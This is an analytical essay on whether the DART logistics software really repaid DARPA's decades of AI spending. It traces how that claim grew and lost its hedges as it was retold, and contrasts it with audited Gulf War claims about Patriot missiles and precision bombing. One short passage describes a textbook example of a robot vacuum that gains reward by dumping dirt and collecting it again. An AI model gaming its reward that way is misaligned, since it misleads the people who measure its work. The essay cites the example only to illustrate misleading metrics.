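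DART may well have helped with what followed, because loading ships and timing their arrival was a harder problem than counting trains. But planners had other software for that too. Berliner and colleagues list four older transport models that the military already used, including RAPIDSIM, the simulation inside DART. A newer program, Transportation Command's Flow and Analysis System, also came into use during the war. Matthews and Holt write that the command hurried it along, and that it could work out transport requirements and arrival dates within two to four hours.

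Without DART, planners would probably have used that system, run the older models more slowly, and done more by hand. GAO found that officials did rely heavily on telephone calls and manual methods, especially early on. Planning the lift would have been more tiring, and some ships and aircraft would have gone less full or to the wrong place. This seems unlikely to have made four months of transport a third more expensive.

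The official reviews don't suggest a saving that large. GAO's discussion of the computer systems behind the lift covers JOPES and the services' databases but doesn't mention DART. This is weak evidence against DART, since GAO was looking for problems and DART was a small prototype. Matthews and Holt praise DART in a single paragraph. They write that European Command used it to change the movement database and develop courses of action, and that it "proved such a success" that Transportation Command wanted to use it to bring the forces home. They give no figure for money, ships or days saved, although they were the command's own historians, worked from its archives, and had good reason to mention a saving of a billion dollars.

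### The best case for the claim

DART's value may have been in faster planning rather than lower transport bills. The army in Germany had 42 days to get a corps to the ports. According to BBN's unverified figures, DART cut a routine plan analysis from three days to one. A staff working through one analysis at a time could then complete 42 in that period instead of 14, which would give it a better chance of finding a late unit before its ship sailed. A commander might gladly pay for that even if the final plan used just as many ships.

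DART could also have saved a lot of money by saving time. In January the lift alone cost $29 million a day, and keeping half a million people in the desert added to that. If each day of waiting cost $100 million in total, DART would have saved about a billion dollars by bringing the ground attack forward ten days, enough to cover the low estimate of ARPA's spending. Covering the high estimate would have taken nineteen days.

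This is the only version of the accounting claim that looks possible, but it rests on two assumptions that nobody has shown to be true. DART would have had to get VII Corps into position more than a week sooner than the planners' other methods, and the date of the ground attack, which began on 24 February, would have had to depend on those units' arrival. Generals also choose the date of an attack for reasons such as weather, diplomacy and the progress of the air war, so getting the units there earlier may not have led to an earlier attack.

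What DART's users did is better evidence of its value than any of the published figures. Transportation Command asked for faster development during a crisis, when its staff had little time for experiments. It then passed the software to another headquarters. Berliner and colleagues write that after the war Transportation Command and other joint commands used DART "extensively" in planning conferences, special studies, exercises and crises. They built DART, so they had a reason to say so, but Matthews and Holt confirm that the command wanted to keep it. Busy people don't usually keep a tool that wastes their time. Still, ARPA had paid for much of it, so the users never had to decide whether it was worth its full cost, let alone the cost of thirty years of research.

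If Victor Reis meant only that the research had been worth having, no one could confirm or refute his opinion from a budget. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001) supports judging research by more than its costs and savings. DARPA commissioned the study to find out how well its products reached the armed services. The institute thought no "single number" could answer the question, and looked at how many products the services had taken up, how often projects succeeded, how useful the results were, and what else DARPA was supposed to do.

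That is a sensible way to judge a research agency, but it doesn't justify the wording that Commerce published in 1994. "More than offset all the money" is a claim about a single number. Anyone who defends it as a judgement of worth has to give up the comparison with thirty years of spending that made it impressive.

### The readings that survive

In 1991 an official could reasonably have made the much smaller claim that DART had paid for itself. The Planning Initiative's whole budget was about $66 million, or 2.5 percent of what the lift cost from November to February, and DART cost only part of that. Fuller ships and fewer wasted flights could have saved $66 million, although nobody has shown that DART did save that much.

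It is also reasonable to say that DART was worth having, and that the war gave ARPA a good reason to continue its planning research. The claim that DART repaid all of ARPA's AI spending is very unlikely to be true if it refers to savings on transport, and unproven if it refers to savings from a shorter wait before the attack. The claim that DART repaid all government spending on AI has the same problems, and involves a larger sum.

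Some of the missing evidence may still be in Transportation Command's archives. Matthews and Holt's notes list a message from European Command to the Secretary of Defense and DARPA about a demonstration of DART, dated 24 November 1990, and a letter of thanks to DARPA's director, dated 7 December. VII Corps was still moving to the ports when the letter was written, so it can't contain a final account of what DART achieved. A short paper on DART from 22 January 1991 and a letter to an Air Force purchasing official, drafted in March, are more promising. None of these documents is still classified. The notes also cite an item in the May 1991 issue of *Armed Forces Journal*, "Darts and Laurels to DARPA's DART", which appeared while Reis was still director and might contain an early version of the remark. To settle how much money DART saved, though, one of these papers would have to compare the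 same move planned with and without DART, and list the ships, flights and days that each plan needed.

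## Gulf War weapon claims that were audited: Patriot and precision bombing, 1991-97

Patriot missiles and laser-guided bombs were automated or computer-guided weapons, though few people then called them AI. Officials and manufacturers praised them as highly as others praised DART, but outsiders checked these claims. Patriot's official success rate against Iraqi missiles was at first near 100 percent. By April 1992 the Army had high confidence in Patriot's success in only 25 percent of engagements, and Congress's auditors later found strong evidence of success in about 9 percent. The F-117 stealth aircraft's bombs had reportedly hit 80 percent of the time, but the auditors put the chance that a planned F-117 strike would hit its target at between 41 and 60 percent.

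### How Patriot's success rate fell

Raytheon designed Patriot to shoot down aircraft. A battery has a radar, a control station and usually eight launchers. Its computer tracks a target, predicts where it will be and guides a missile there. The missile explodes nearby and sprays the target with metal fragments.

In the 1980s the Army adapted Patriot to stop short-range ballistic missiles. But Iraq's al-Hussein, an extended-range Soviet Scud, flew faster than the missiles the Army had prepared for. *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO auditor Richard Davis's testimony to a House subcommittee (Davis, 1992), credits the Army and its contractor with adapting the software in less than a week. They also increased the supply of upgraded missiles from three in August 1990 to about 600 in the Gulf region by the end of January 1991.

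On 20 January 1991 a military spokesman in Riyadh announced that Patriots had shot down nine of ten Scuds, including all four aimed at the city. A reporter at the briefing had just come back from a crater in the city, about ten feet deep, beside a building with its back blown out. The spokesman had no information about it. Hildreth (1992), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reports the exchange in *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*.

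General Schwarzkopf once put Patriot's record at 33 for 33, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?*. On 15 February, President Bush told workers at a Raytheon factory, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. After the war, officials still gave Congress a figure of 96 percent, but the numbers later fell and the definitions changed.

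| Date | Official claim | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | 41 of 42 Scuds | Patriot "intercepted" the Scud |
| December 1991 to February 1992 | Over 80 percent in Saudi Arabia, over 50 percent in Israel, about 70 percent overall | Patriot destroyed or disabled the warhead, or knocked it outside the protected area |
| April 1992 | 70 percent in Saudi Arabia, 40 percent in Israel | Patriot hit the Scud but did not necessarily destroy it |
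| April 1992 | 25 percent | The Army had high confidence that Patriot destroyed the warhead |

During the war, crews judged hits partly by a "probable kill" signal from the computer. The House Government Operations Committee's *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* explains that this signal meant only that a Patriot had exploded near the point where the computer expected the target to be. The fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed for a likely kill, and the computer would still record a probable kill. People also mistook flashes in the sky for hits, because Patriots that missed self-destructed.

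Scuds often broke apart as they fell, leaving several objects for Patriot to track. The committee found that at least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired were launched at debris or false targets. A success rate per Scud leaves out those wasted missiles. The Army's deputy project manager told GAO that the number of Patriots fired had no bearing on effectiveness, but a commander with a limited supply would surely want to know how many were being used.

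The Army based its 70 percent figure mainly on two documents. One was a spreadsheet that an Army manager had compiled, largely from telephone calls, to keep colleagues informed about the war. Davis testified that in several cases operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The manager wasn't surprised by the errors, because the spreadsheet was never meant to analyze Patriot's performance.

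The other document was a draft study of damage on the ground, covering about a third of the Saudi engagements. One engineer had gathered the evidence in 24 days in Saudi Arabia, visiting sites days or weeks after the impacts, when the craters had often been filled in. One photograph of a "disabled warhead" actually showed a fuel tank.

The engineer assumed that Patriot had destroyed a warhead unless someone found damage from it, even though some units hadn't looked. Hildreth accepted that this might be reasonable over a crowded city, but in open desert a warhead could explode without witnesses, and a dud would leave little damage anywhere. The committee also pointed out that some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged broke up and landed with dud or partly burned warheads. If a crew had fired at one of them, the Army would have treated its condition as evidence of a successful interception.

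GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (September 1992) reviewed the cases in which the Army was most confident. It reports strong evidence for about 9 percent, such as Patriot fragments in a recovered Scud, or radar data showing that the Scud had slowed sharply and shed debris. The evidence for another 16 percent was weaker, and might show only that a Patriot had come close. The two figures add up to the Army's 25 percent, so both are apparently shares of all the Scuds engaged. Nine percent of the 47 threatening Scuds that Time counted would be about four.

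GAO did not conclude that Patriot had destroyed only those four. The Army hadn't collected the data needed to establish the true number.

### The argument over the television footage

Theodore Postol, a professor of security policy at MIT, studied news film of Patriot engagements. Postol (1992) told the House subcommittee that he had footage of roughly 30 percent of the engagements, and that in about 25 interception attempts, all but two to four Patriots had missed by hundreds of metres or more.

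Postol compared Patriot to a shotgun. Its fragments spread over an area that grows with the square of the distance, so a target 30 metres away is one-ninth as likely to be hit as one at 10 metres, and a target 100 metres away is one-hundredth as likely.

Two other witnesses, Peter Zimmerman and Charles Zraket, disputed this with charts and tapes that Raytheon had prepared. An ordinary video camera records a frame every thirtieth of a second, during which a Scud could travel 35 metres. Zimmerman argued that a perfect interception would therefore look like an explosion behind the Scud.

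This is a good objection to calling an apparent 35-metre gap a miss, but it doesn't explain gaps of hundreds of metres, which would take several frames to open up. Postol also had evidence that didn't depend on the exact moment of the explosion. In one sequence of photographs, a Scud's warhead continues past an exploding Patriot and blows up on the ground about 11 seconds later.

According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), three Patriots fell back to earth and exploded on the night of 25 January 1991, two of them in residential areas. The Army blamed Scuds for the damage in Tel Aviv, but an ABC cameraman had filmed the Patriots falling, and an Israeli defence spokesman acknowledged to the network that they were responsible.

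Zraket preferred to judge Patriot by the damage on the ground. A Scud's explosives could demolish most houses, so he thought the lack of widespread devastation in populated areas showed that something had stopped the warheads. But this argument has the same weakness as the Army's damage study, because some Scuds failed on their own. Reuven Pedatzur, an Israeli defence analyst, testified that Israeli officers credited Patriot with hitting one warhead and perhaps partly damaging two others.

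Major General Jay Garner, who spoke for the Army, called Patriot's work "a miracle performance". The Army said it knew that Patriot had succeeded operationally but lacked scientific proof, because it had been fighting a war and not running a test range. That explains the poor data, but not why the Army had published such precise percentages. The Army had also paid Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, $520,000 to help analyse the system's performance.

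GAO accepted neither the Army's spreadsheet nor Postol's film as conclusive. For its report *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), GAO consulted experts from universities, industry and government, who considered the television videos unreliable for counting hits and misses. Lewis and Postol nevertheless published a longer analysis, *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), which describes many misses and a few hits that left the warhead intact.

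An independent panel, reporting in *Technical debate over Patriot performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), couldn't reconcile the Army's scores with the video analysis and found an "absolute contradiction" between them. Two Raytheon employees and Zimmerman replied in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that Postol and Lewis had defined success so strictly that Patriot was almost certain to fail. They also thought the dispute hardly mattered any more because Patriot had had two major upgrades since the war.

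The upgrades matter to anyone buying Patriot today, but they don't support the claims made in 1991. The film doesn't provide a reliable success rate, but the film and the Army's scaling back of its own claims leave little reason to believe that Patriot stopped 41 of 42 Scuds.

### The clock error at Dhahran

Any success rate based on Scuds "engaged" leaves out Patriot's deadliest failure, because the crew never fired. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 people and wounding 98, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

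When the radar first detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts its next position from its speed and the time since the last detection. The radar system then processes signals only from the range gate, a small region around that position. If it finds the object there, it confirms that the object is a Scud and keeps tracking it.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer multiplied by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer had room for only 24 bits and cut off the rest. The stored number was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so each tick lost about 0.0000000954 seconds. In 100 hours the clock ticked 3.6 million times:

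*3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.343 seconds*

At about 2,000 metres a second, a Scud travels 687 metres in that time. GAO calculated the effect for different running times.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

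After Patriot had been running for about 20 hours, the Scud would be at the edge of the gate, and Patriot would lose it. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours, so its gate was off by about five times as much.

*Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, by the computer scientist Skeel, explains why the slow clock mattered. A slow clock shouldn't matter much if the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses, because both readings are slow by almost the same amount and the errors cancel. But programmers had added a more accurate conversion routine to help Patriot deal with fast missiles, and they didn't insert it in all of the about half a dozen places in the software that needed it, so the errors didn't always cancel.

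Suppose two pulses come exactly one second apart after 100 hours. The old routine converts their times to 359,999.6567 and 360,000.6567 seconds. Both are off by the same amount, so the computer still finds the correct gap of one second. But only part of the software had been corrected. If the computer uses the new routine for the second pulse only, that time becomes 360,001.0000 seconds and the gap becomes 1.3433 seconds. The computer then looks for the Scud 687 metres too far along its path.

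The Army had received a warning two weeks earlier, on 11 February, when the Patriot office got Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50 percent after 20 hours, and Patriot would stop tracking a Scud. Army officials didn't work this out, because they assumed that other crews never left their systems on for so long. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned crews about "very long run times", without saying how long that was. Restarting the computer every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented the problem. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

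Israeli commanders had this data because they had attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had portable recorders too, but didn't use them for fear that the recorders might shut the system down. Their caution was reasonable when a Scud could arrive at any moment, but it left the Army without some of the best evidence for the later argument about success rates.

### The bombing figures

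The F-117 strikes were better documented. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), the public version of a classified 1996 report, compares claims about the air war with strike databases, damage reports and interviews with more than 100 pilots.

The Pentagon had told Congress that F-117s dropped 2,040 bombs and hit their targets with 1,634 of them, or 80 percent. The wing that flew the F-117s listed 1,677 hits in its own strike database. GAO questioned 535 of those. The wing had no video for 96 of them, and for 69 the video was faulty or didn't show the impact. In 49 entries, remarks such as "Hit on wrong bunker" conflicted with the reported hit. The largest group was 360 entries that recorded how far the bomb had missed its aiming point. Some entries had more than one of these problems.

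A deliberately pessimistic estimate, which removes all the questionable hits, leaves 1,142, or about 55 percent of the bombs dropped. Half of the 360 bombs with recorded distances landed within five metres of the aiming point, close enough to destroy many targets. Counting all 360 as hits raises the rate to a little over 70 percent, but that includes one bomb that landed 540 feet from its aiming point.

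The wing had relaxed its rules for counting hits during the war. In peacetime training, it treated a miss of more than three feet as a gross error and counted any bomb without video as a miss. In the Gulf, it counted a hit if the bomb had probably harmed the enemy, and sometimes accepted the pilot's word for it. That was a sensible way to decide whether to attack again, but the Air Force publicly described a much stricter test, in which a bomb that hit the right building but missed the chosen spot counted as a miss.

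GAO then accounted for the quarter of 2,271 planned strikes that crews abandoned without dropping their bombs, mostly because of bad weather. With these included, the chance that a planned strike would hit its target was between 41 percent (0.75 × 0.55) and 60 percent (0.75 × 0.80). The 80 percent figure, if accurate, is reasonable for comparing bombs, but a commander deciding how many aircraft to send needs the 41 to 60 percent range.

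The Pentagon accepted that GAO had corrected "exaggerated information", but said that two out of every five bombs delivered had been on target and that this was still a great advance in accuracy. This misreading of GAO's result made the bombs seem less accurate, because two in five was GAO's lowest estimate of the share of planned strikes that hit their targets, counting those in which no bomb fell.

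GAO tested several other claims in the same way.

| Claim | Who made it | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| F-117s struck 37 important targets on the first night and collapsed Iraq's air defences | Lockheed | The wing reported hits on 21 of the 37. Of 11 air-defence targets assessed for damage, 8 needed another attack. |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles had a 98 percent launch success rate | Pentagon | The figure was misleading because it implied accuracy that the missiles did not achieve. |
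| "One target, one bomb" | Texas Instruments | In a sample of 20 targets, aircraft dropped an average of four guided bombs on each, and never fewer than two. |
| A-6 aircraft found and destroyed targets "in any weather" | Grumman | Clouds, smoke and humidity limited the sensors that guided bombs depended on. |

The 98 percent figure for the Tomahawk was accurate but easy to misunderstand. It counted the missiles that went on to cruise towards their targets after the Navy launched them, 282 of 288, whether or not they hit. Later analysis of 230 missiles found that about as many had failed to reach the target area as had hit their targets. The hit rate remains classified, but this means it can't have been much above half.

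GAO's count of guided bombs only partly reflects the weapon's accuracy, so it is less damaging to Texas Instruments than it first looks. The Pentagon pointed out that a reinforced bunker might need several direct hits. Planners also ordered unnecessary attacks because they didn't know what earlier bombs had done. In one case, aircraft hit a bunker with at least seven bombs, although the third and fourth had already done enough damage. The company's slogan was still false as a description of the war.

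Some manufacturers admitted to GAO that they had relied on hearsay, but GAO found that their claims were not appreciably less accurate than many of the Pentagon's. A buyer therefore couldn't rely on the Pentagon to correct a manufacturer's advertising.

The audit angered the Air Force's supporters. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Launches a Dud* complains that GAO gave the impression that stealth aircraft and guided bombs were no better than older, cheaper weapons. The criticism is partly fair, because GAO's data could easily have hidden a real difference. GAO found no clear link between cost and performance, but it had damage assessments for only 357 of 862 strategic targets, and several kinds of aircraft had often attacked the same target. The criticism applies less to the F-117 figures, which came from the wing's own records. GAO also acknowledged that guided bombs could destroy small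 targets with fewer bombs, and that the F-117 may well have been the most accurate aircraft in the war.

### Why outsiders could check these claims

Supporters of Patriot and the F-117 had made claims about countable events. American sensors detected Scud launches, every Scud came down somewhere, and the F-117 wing recorded each strike. An auditor could therefore check the evidence for each claimed success and subtract those that had none from the total. Nobody could do this with the payback claim for DART, because it came without a figure for the savings.

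Much of the evidence also came from people who did not answer to the Pentagon. Reporters filmed Patriot interceptions and visited craters, and Israel kept its own data. DART, by contrast, ran on computers inside military headquarters, where journalists were unlikely to see its mistakes. People at a dock could have seen that a ship was late, but not whether the software had caused the delay, reduced it or played no part.

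Congress gave the critics access and a public hearing. On 7 April 1992, auditors, independent experts, the Army and Raytheon all testified to the same subcommittee. GAO and Hildreth had read classified files and could publish unclassified reviews of them, so Sullivan and colleagues could later examine the dispute without using secret material.

Claims about Patriot attracted opponents because the stakes were high. Hildreth noted that the missile's reputation helped justify budget requests for it and for a much larger programme of missile defence. Soldiers might also die if commanders trusted it too much. DART was cheap by comparison, and no known disaster prompted anyone to investigate it. The specialists best able to question DART's value mostly worked in the field that benefited from its reputation.

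Even so, auditors could have partly tested DART by comparing the arrival dates its simulation predicted with the dates units actually arrived, after allowing for later changes to the plan. That would have shown how accurate the forecasts were, though not how much money DART had saved. There is no known record of such a comparison.

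## How the DART story was retold after 1996

After 1996 the payback claim appeared in an essay on research funding, a textbook and a professional magazine, and on the web. The Commerce Department had written in 1994 only that DART had "reportedly" repaid ARPA's spending on AI, but most later writers left out that doubt and named DARPA or Victor Reis as the source. None of the six versions compared below cites a document in which DARPA or Reis made the claim. The versions also differ on how much DART repaid. In the one with the lowest total, it repaid only AI spending during Strategic Computing, while in others it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years.

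### Putting DARPA's name to the claim

David Waltz, a computer scientist at the NEC Research Institute, wrote the essay *Artificial Intelligence* for the Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and research laboratories. He probably finished it around the end of 1996, because it has that year's copyright date but mentions Microsoft's Office 97. Waltz wrote that DARPA had reported that DART had "completely repaid its three decades of investment in AI research".

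Commerce had not identified its source. Waltz made hearsay look like an agency's finding by naming DARPA, though he didn't say when or where DARPA had reported it. He could well have heard it from someone at DARPA. He was president-elect of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and had spent nine years at Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel computers that Strategic Computing had supported. He was also making a case in his essay that AI's successes depended on federal money and that future ones would need more of it.

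Waltz presented DART as an example of the automatic scheduling that factories used to cope with changing orders. But the wartime DART assigned loads to ships using RAPIDSIM, a simulation older than the AI programme he was crediting.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig repeated the claim in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. The second edition (2003) includes DART among its examples of what AI could do, alongside a spacecraft that planned its own operations and a program that solved crosswords. They write that DARPA said "this single application" had more than paid back the agency's thirty-year investment in AI. Their source for the software's use in the war is a 1994 book chapter by Steve Cross, who had managed DART for DARPA, and Edward Walker, but they cite no source for DARPA's statement.

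Their wording is closer to Commerce's "more than offset" than to Waltz's "completely repaid", so they may have worked from the Commerce assessment or from something based on it. If so, DARPA's "statement" may have been a rumour that another department had passed on.

Russell and Norvig also write that DART could generate a plan in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods. But the wartime version had no plan generator, and BBN claimed that it saved much less time.

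In the textbook's fourth edition, Russell and Norvig use a robot vacuum cleaner to show how a poor measure of success can mislead. A robot rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up can score well by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again, so it is better to reward a clean floor. Saving hours of planning is a bit like picking up dirt. The hours are easy to count, but the military wanted its forces in place on time.

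Not every retelling included the payback claim. One university lecturer put the textbook's examples on a slide, including the "50,000 vehicles, cargo, and people" that DART could supposedly handle at once, but left out the sentence about repayment.

### Reis and the general's praise

Sara Hedberg's article *DART: Revolutionizing Logistics Planning* appeared in the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems* in May 2002. Citing Reis, she wrote that DART had paid back all thirty years of DARPA's investment in AI "in a matter of a few months".

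This is the earliest known version in which Reis talks explicitly about repayment. Grosz and Davis had reported in 1994 that he thought DART "justified" the investment, and Commerce's account from the same year had mentioned the thirty years and the money. Hedberg may have combined these two accounts. She may also have spoken to Reis, which would make her sentence better evidence of his opinion than either account. But Reis didn't mention DART when DARPA interviewed him about his career five years later.

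The period of a few months is a new detail, and it makes the claim harder to believe, because the whole saving would then have had to come from that winter's transport or from a shorter war.

Hedberg also reports General Schwarzkopf's praise of the logistics community and follows it with credit to DART, so a reader could easily conclude that the general had praised the software. Thousands of people had worked on the lift, with many other tools, and Schwarzkopf could have praised their work without having heard of DART.

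The logistics were also less successful than the praise implies. Route Fifty's *Problems in first Gulf War spurred new system* (2003) reports that the military unloaded more than 500 ships and 10,000 aircraft, but that much of the material never reached the people who needed it. Thousands of forty-foot containers piled up at the ports, many labelled only "general cargo", and units still waiting for supplies sent in more requests. DART was not to blame, since it couldn't tell planners what was inside a badly labelled container, but supporters who excuse it on those grounds can't also credit it with the whole lift.

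### The history that DARPA commissioned

The most cautious version of the claim is in Roland and Shiman's history, which also came out in 2002. DARPA had commissioned it ten years earlier, while Strategic Computing was still running.

Alex Roland, a historian at Duke University, proposed a 400-page book that would take three years. In November 1992 he and Philip Shiman met Stephen Squires, who ran one of DARPA's computing offices. Squires wanted the book to rely mainly on interviews with him and his colleagues and to tell the story as they saw it. The historians insisted on checking the interviews against other evidence. Roland later thought both sides had left the meeting believing they had won the argument.

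The contract took eight months to settle because the two sides disagreed about who would control the findings. Duke offered the historians' "best effort" to explain the programme, while DARPA's agents wanted a manuscript that DARPA found acceptable. The first contract largely followed Duke's terms, but the second, signed in February 1995, required the buyer's approval before publication.

Howard Frank, the new head of the office, soon decided to cancel DARPA's funding for the history. He thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash if DARPA had paid for it, and the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. The worry was reasonable, but it meant DARPA could accept almost no honest result. Frank agreed to continue the funding, then changed his mind again. Roland ended the contract early, and he and Duke covered the shortfall.

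The historians Roland and Shiman also had trouble with the evidence. At one meeting, members of the project's advisory board dismissed a document because it had been written to suit Congress. Roland and Shiman asked whether any document from the programme could be taken at face value. The advisers found the question intriguing but couldn't think of one that could. Roland and Shiman suspected that the advisers had an interest in giving this answer, because their own memories would count for more if the documents were unreliable.

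In their conclusion, they write that DART "is said to" have contributed enough to the war "to justify all the expenditures made on AI during SC" (Strategic Computing). They don't say who said it, and the sentence has no note. They tried to check each important point against both interviews and documents, but apparently didn't do so for this claim.

This is a much smaller claim than repaying thirty years of research. Strategic Computing's budget for AI research was about $20 million a year in the mid-1980s, so ten years at that rate would come to roughly $200 million. Even the low estimate for ARPA's spending on AI by 1990 is three times that. But their phrase is vague enough that it could also include AI in the application projects, or DARPA's separate AI budget, and the programme continued for two years after the war. It is unclear whether they meant to correct the larger claim or had heard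 a different one.

They had several chances to hear it. In August 1994, the month Commerce released its assessment, they interviewed Barry Boehm, who had funded DART. They also attended that year's AAAI conference, where speakers were urging one another to publicise AI's successes. Their word "justify" matches the remark that Grosz and Davis attributed to Reis, but this only hints at the source.

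Roland and Shiman knew less about DART than about the programme's larger projects. They call it the "Dynamic Analysis and Reprogramming Tool", though the R stood for "Replanning". A reviewer of their book wrote in *Computer technology*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that it concentrates on individuals, treats the technology in little depth and has a few errors. Their sentence about DART is therefore better evidence that people were telling the story than that it was true, and they acknowledge by writing "is said to" that they were repeating it.

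### Overselling and review

Roland and Shiman end the book with an argument about why claims like this go unchecked. Agencies need money for expensive research with unpredictable results, so they justify it with hyperbole. Over time, the historians argue, agencies "promise what they must and obfuscate when they fail". Congress then moves on to the next proposal, and nobody reviews the old one.

Strategic Computing fits this description well. DARPA let it end on 30 June 1993 without a public accounting, having already turned its attention to high-performance computing. The historians found no record of the programme's cost in their research, so Roland had to file a freedom of information request in 1998. Roland received account listings totalling $1,000,417,775.68, which did not show whether DARPA had paid out the money or only committed it.

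The argument is weaker where it implies a deliberate cover-up. Roland himself writes that DARPA's staff seldom seemed to be hiding anything, and couldn't see why historians would want some of the files. Congress's auditors examined DARPA's high-performance computing in 1993 and severely criticised it for neglecting software. Congress could have ordered a similar review of Strategic Computing, so it shares the responsibility.

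Roland and Shiman recommend that Congress require such a review whenever it funds research on this scale. In 1993, reviewers could have asked the planners at Transportation Command what they had changed because of DART, while they still remembered and before the claim appeared in a textbook.

The historians conclude that Strategic Computing failed to connect its parts into intelligent machines, but that it "probably spent its funding as effectively as any government research program". That judgment about the funding would also have benefited from a review, because they don't compare the programme with any other. Their evidence supports the more limited conclusion that some parts, such as parallel computers and a service that made experimental chips for universities, were useful.

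Salisbury (2020), a defence technology researcher at Birkbeck College in London, is less forgiving in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*. She acknowledges progress in speech recognition and language, but writes that recovering some treasure from a wreck "does not mean the ship has not sunk". She argues that this progress doesn't make up for the programme's cost and its distance from the original goals.

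She gives further evidence that DARPA preferred to forget the programme. Its managers drew up a plan for a second phase that made "machine intelligence" part of "software" instead of a separate part of the design, but DARPA never released the plan. She writes that after 1988 neither DARPA's annual reports nor testimony to Congress mentioned Strategic Computing.

Salisbury doesn't mention DART, although she asks whether modest progress in AI was worth its cost to taxpayers. If DART had repaid all of DARPA's AI spending, the answer would be yes. Her judgement about value for money would then be wrong, though she would still be right that the programme over-promised, since nobody had promised DART in 1983. She may have doubted the repayment claim, not known about it, or thought DART too small to include. Readers who know only her article and readers who know only Hedberg's would have nearly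 opposite views of what the Pentagon got for its money.

### How citations made the claim look stronger

*ARPA and SCI*, an online review of Roland and Shiman's book, shows how much a claim can change in a single retelling. The reviewer writes that, according to the historians, DART "saved the DoD more money than the whole SCI program combined cost". SCI stands for Strategic Computing Initiative, the programme's original name.

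The historians had written that DART was said to have justified the spending on AI. The review omits "is said to" and describes a saving of money instead of a contribution to the war. It also includes chips and parallel computers in the spending, which brings the total to $1 billion.

The reviewer also says the book cites Hedberg's article for the claim. But Roland and Shiman cite nothing for that sentence, and they had probably finished the book before her article appeared, since its Library of Congress number is from 2001. The mistake makes the historians' hearsay appear to have a published source.

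The same review calls the programme's self-driving vehicles "useless" and points out that if DART did repay DARPA's spending on AI, that might show how expensive wars are, how badly the military planned its logistics, or how little DARPA had spent, so the reviewer was not promoting DARPA. The review was still online in 2026, and anyone who used it instead of the book would get a version of the claim that the historians did not write.

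The DART entry in a popular, volunteer-edited online encyclopedia goes further, stating as fact that by 1995 DART had offset everything DARPA had spent on AI in the previous thirty years. It cites Hedberg and *Machines, the Military, and Strategic Thought*, a 2004 article by Antonio Lopez, Jerome Comello and William Cleckner in the Army journal *Military Review*. The year 1995 doesn't fit Hedberg's "few months". It may come from the *Military Review* article, or from confusion with the year a magazine published a summary of the Commerce assessment.

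The editors also write that DART "solved several logistical nightmares" and saved the military "millions of dollars". The first phrase seems to be a plural version of Commerce's 1994 phrase, "the logistical nightmare". The savings claim is a more serious problem, because a few million dollars would have repaid less than one percent of what DARPA had spent on AI. The editors don't notice that this conflicts with their statement, in the same entry, that DART repaid that spending.

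| Year | Version | Source given for the claim | Spending repaid or justified | Time taken | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1996 | Waltz | DARPA, no document | DARPA's AI research over three decades | Not given | Attributed to DARPA |
| 2002 | Roland and Shiman | None | AI during Strategic Computing, 1983–93 | Not given | "Is said to" |
| 2002 | Hedberg | Victor Reis | DARPA's AI research over 30 years | "A few months" | Attributed to Reis |
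| 2003 | Russell and Norvig, second edition | DARPA, no document | More than DARPA's 30-year investment in AI | Not given | Attributed to DARPA |
| 2018 or later | *ARPA and SCI* | Roland and Shiman, Hedberg | All of Strategic Computing | Not given | No hedge |
| Undated | Online encyclopedia | Hedberg, *Military Review* | DARPA's AI research over 30 years | By 1995 | Stated as fact |

The claim appears in a textbook, a magazine and an encyclopedia, but their agreement is strong evidence only if they got their information separately. The encyclopedia's editors relied partly on Hedberg, and both Hedberg and the textbook may have drawn on the 1994 reports. All of these versions could go back to one remark by Reis.

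Hedges also tend to disappear as people copy a claim. Suppose each writer has an 80 percent chance of keeping the word "reportedly". After five retellings, the chance that it is still there is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. Someone who reads the claim without the hedge has no reason to add it, so it usually stays lost unless somebody checks the original.

### Carelessness or self-interest

Most of the changes look innocent, and are roughly what one would expect from busy people summarising something they had read or heard. If people had altered the claim to help AI, it should have grown steadily, but it didn't. Roland and Shiman's version involves far less money than Waltz's. The encyclopedia's editors allow four years for a repayment that Hedberg puts at a few months, and the lecturer left out the repayment.

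The writers with the most to gain from the story were also among the more careful in retelling it. Grosz and Davis said that Reis's remark was second-hand, and Commerce included the word "reportedly", although both were arguing for federal support of AI. The reviewer in *ARPA and SCI* and the encyclopedia's editors had no obvious budget to defend, yet they expressed the least doubt. Waltz, the main exception, was arguing for research money and removed the uncertainty.

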